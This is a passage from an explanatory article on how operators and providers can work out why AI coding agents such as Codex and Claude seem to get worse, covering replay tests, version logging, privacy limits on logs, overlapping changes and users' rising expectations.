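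Some faults can be tested only on the user's own computer. To check for the library bug, Fitch ran a command that prints the environment variables in an ordinary terminal, then had Codex run it too. If a variable had a value in the terminal but was empty in Codex, Codex had removed it. This check doesn't depend on the model's random choices, so it doesn't need a large sample.

Operators can replay requests, swap layers and search their own history only if they know what was running. *Multi-Axis Agent Bisection* recommends recording the exact model version, prompt, tool list, document index and sampling settings with every run. It also proposes changing no more than two of these between evaluations, which leaves at most four combinations to test. *Don't Blame the Model* (2026), a guide for Codex users, suggests starting an agent's instruction file with a note of the last test set it passed,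 the success rate and the token use. When quality falls, the operator has a baseline for that exact version of the file.

If a replay points to the provider, the operator usually cannot trace the decline any further, because it cannot swap the provider's serving stack. The provider can run the same weights on every type of chip, compare server groups and reverse a suspected change, but it often lacks the code, documents and tool settings that made a customer's task fail.

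### Privacy, overlapping changes and rising expectations

Privacy rules limit what a provider can learn from its own records. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's engineers had restricted access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. This restriction protected users but kept engineers from reading many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Feedback commands partly solve the problem, because a user who sends a report chooses to share the conversation. However, users who send reports may not be typical, and someone working on confidential code may be unable to send one.

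Overlapping changes make user reports confusing. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on the day of the August 2025 load-balancing change, Anthropic did not connect the two at first, because the change was routine and many users still had normal results. Sorting complaints by date, version, platform and hardware can reveal a pattern that doesn't show in the total. OpenAI's improved feedback command made this possible for Codex. Complaints without these details, such as "it got worse", can't be sorted this way.

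Rising expectations are harder to investigate because they don't correspond to any software change. Users may be giving the agent harder tasks or judging the same work more strictly. Replaying an old task shows whether the agent can still do it, which controls for harder tasks but not for stricter judgement.

An investigator can test whether users have become stricter in much the same way as testing for drift in an AI grader. Users who rated answers in March rate them again, undated and mixed with new answers to the same tasks. If they rate the March answers lower than they did the first time, their standards have risen. Neither OpenAI's report on Codex nor Anthropic's two postmortems describe such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the dissatisfaction in those cases came from higher standards.
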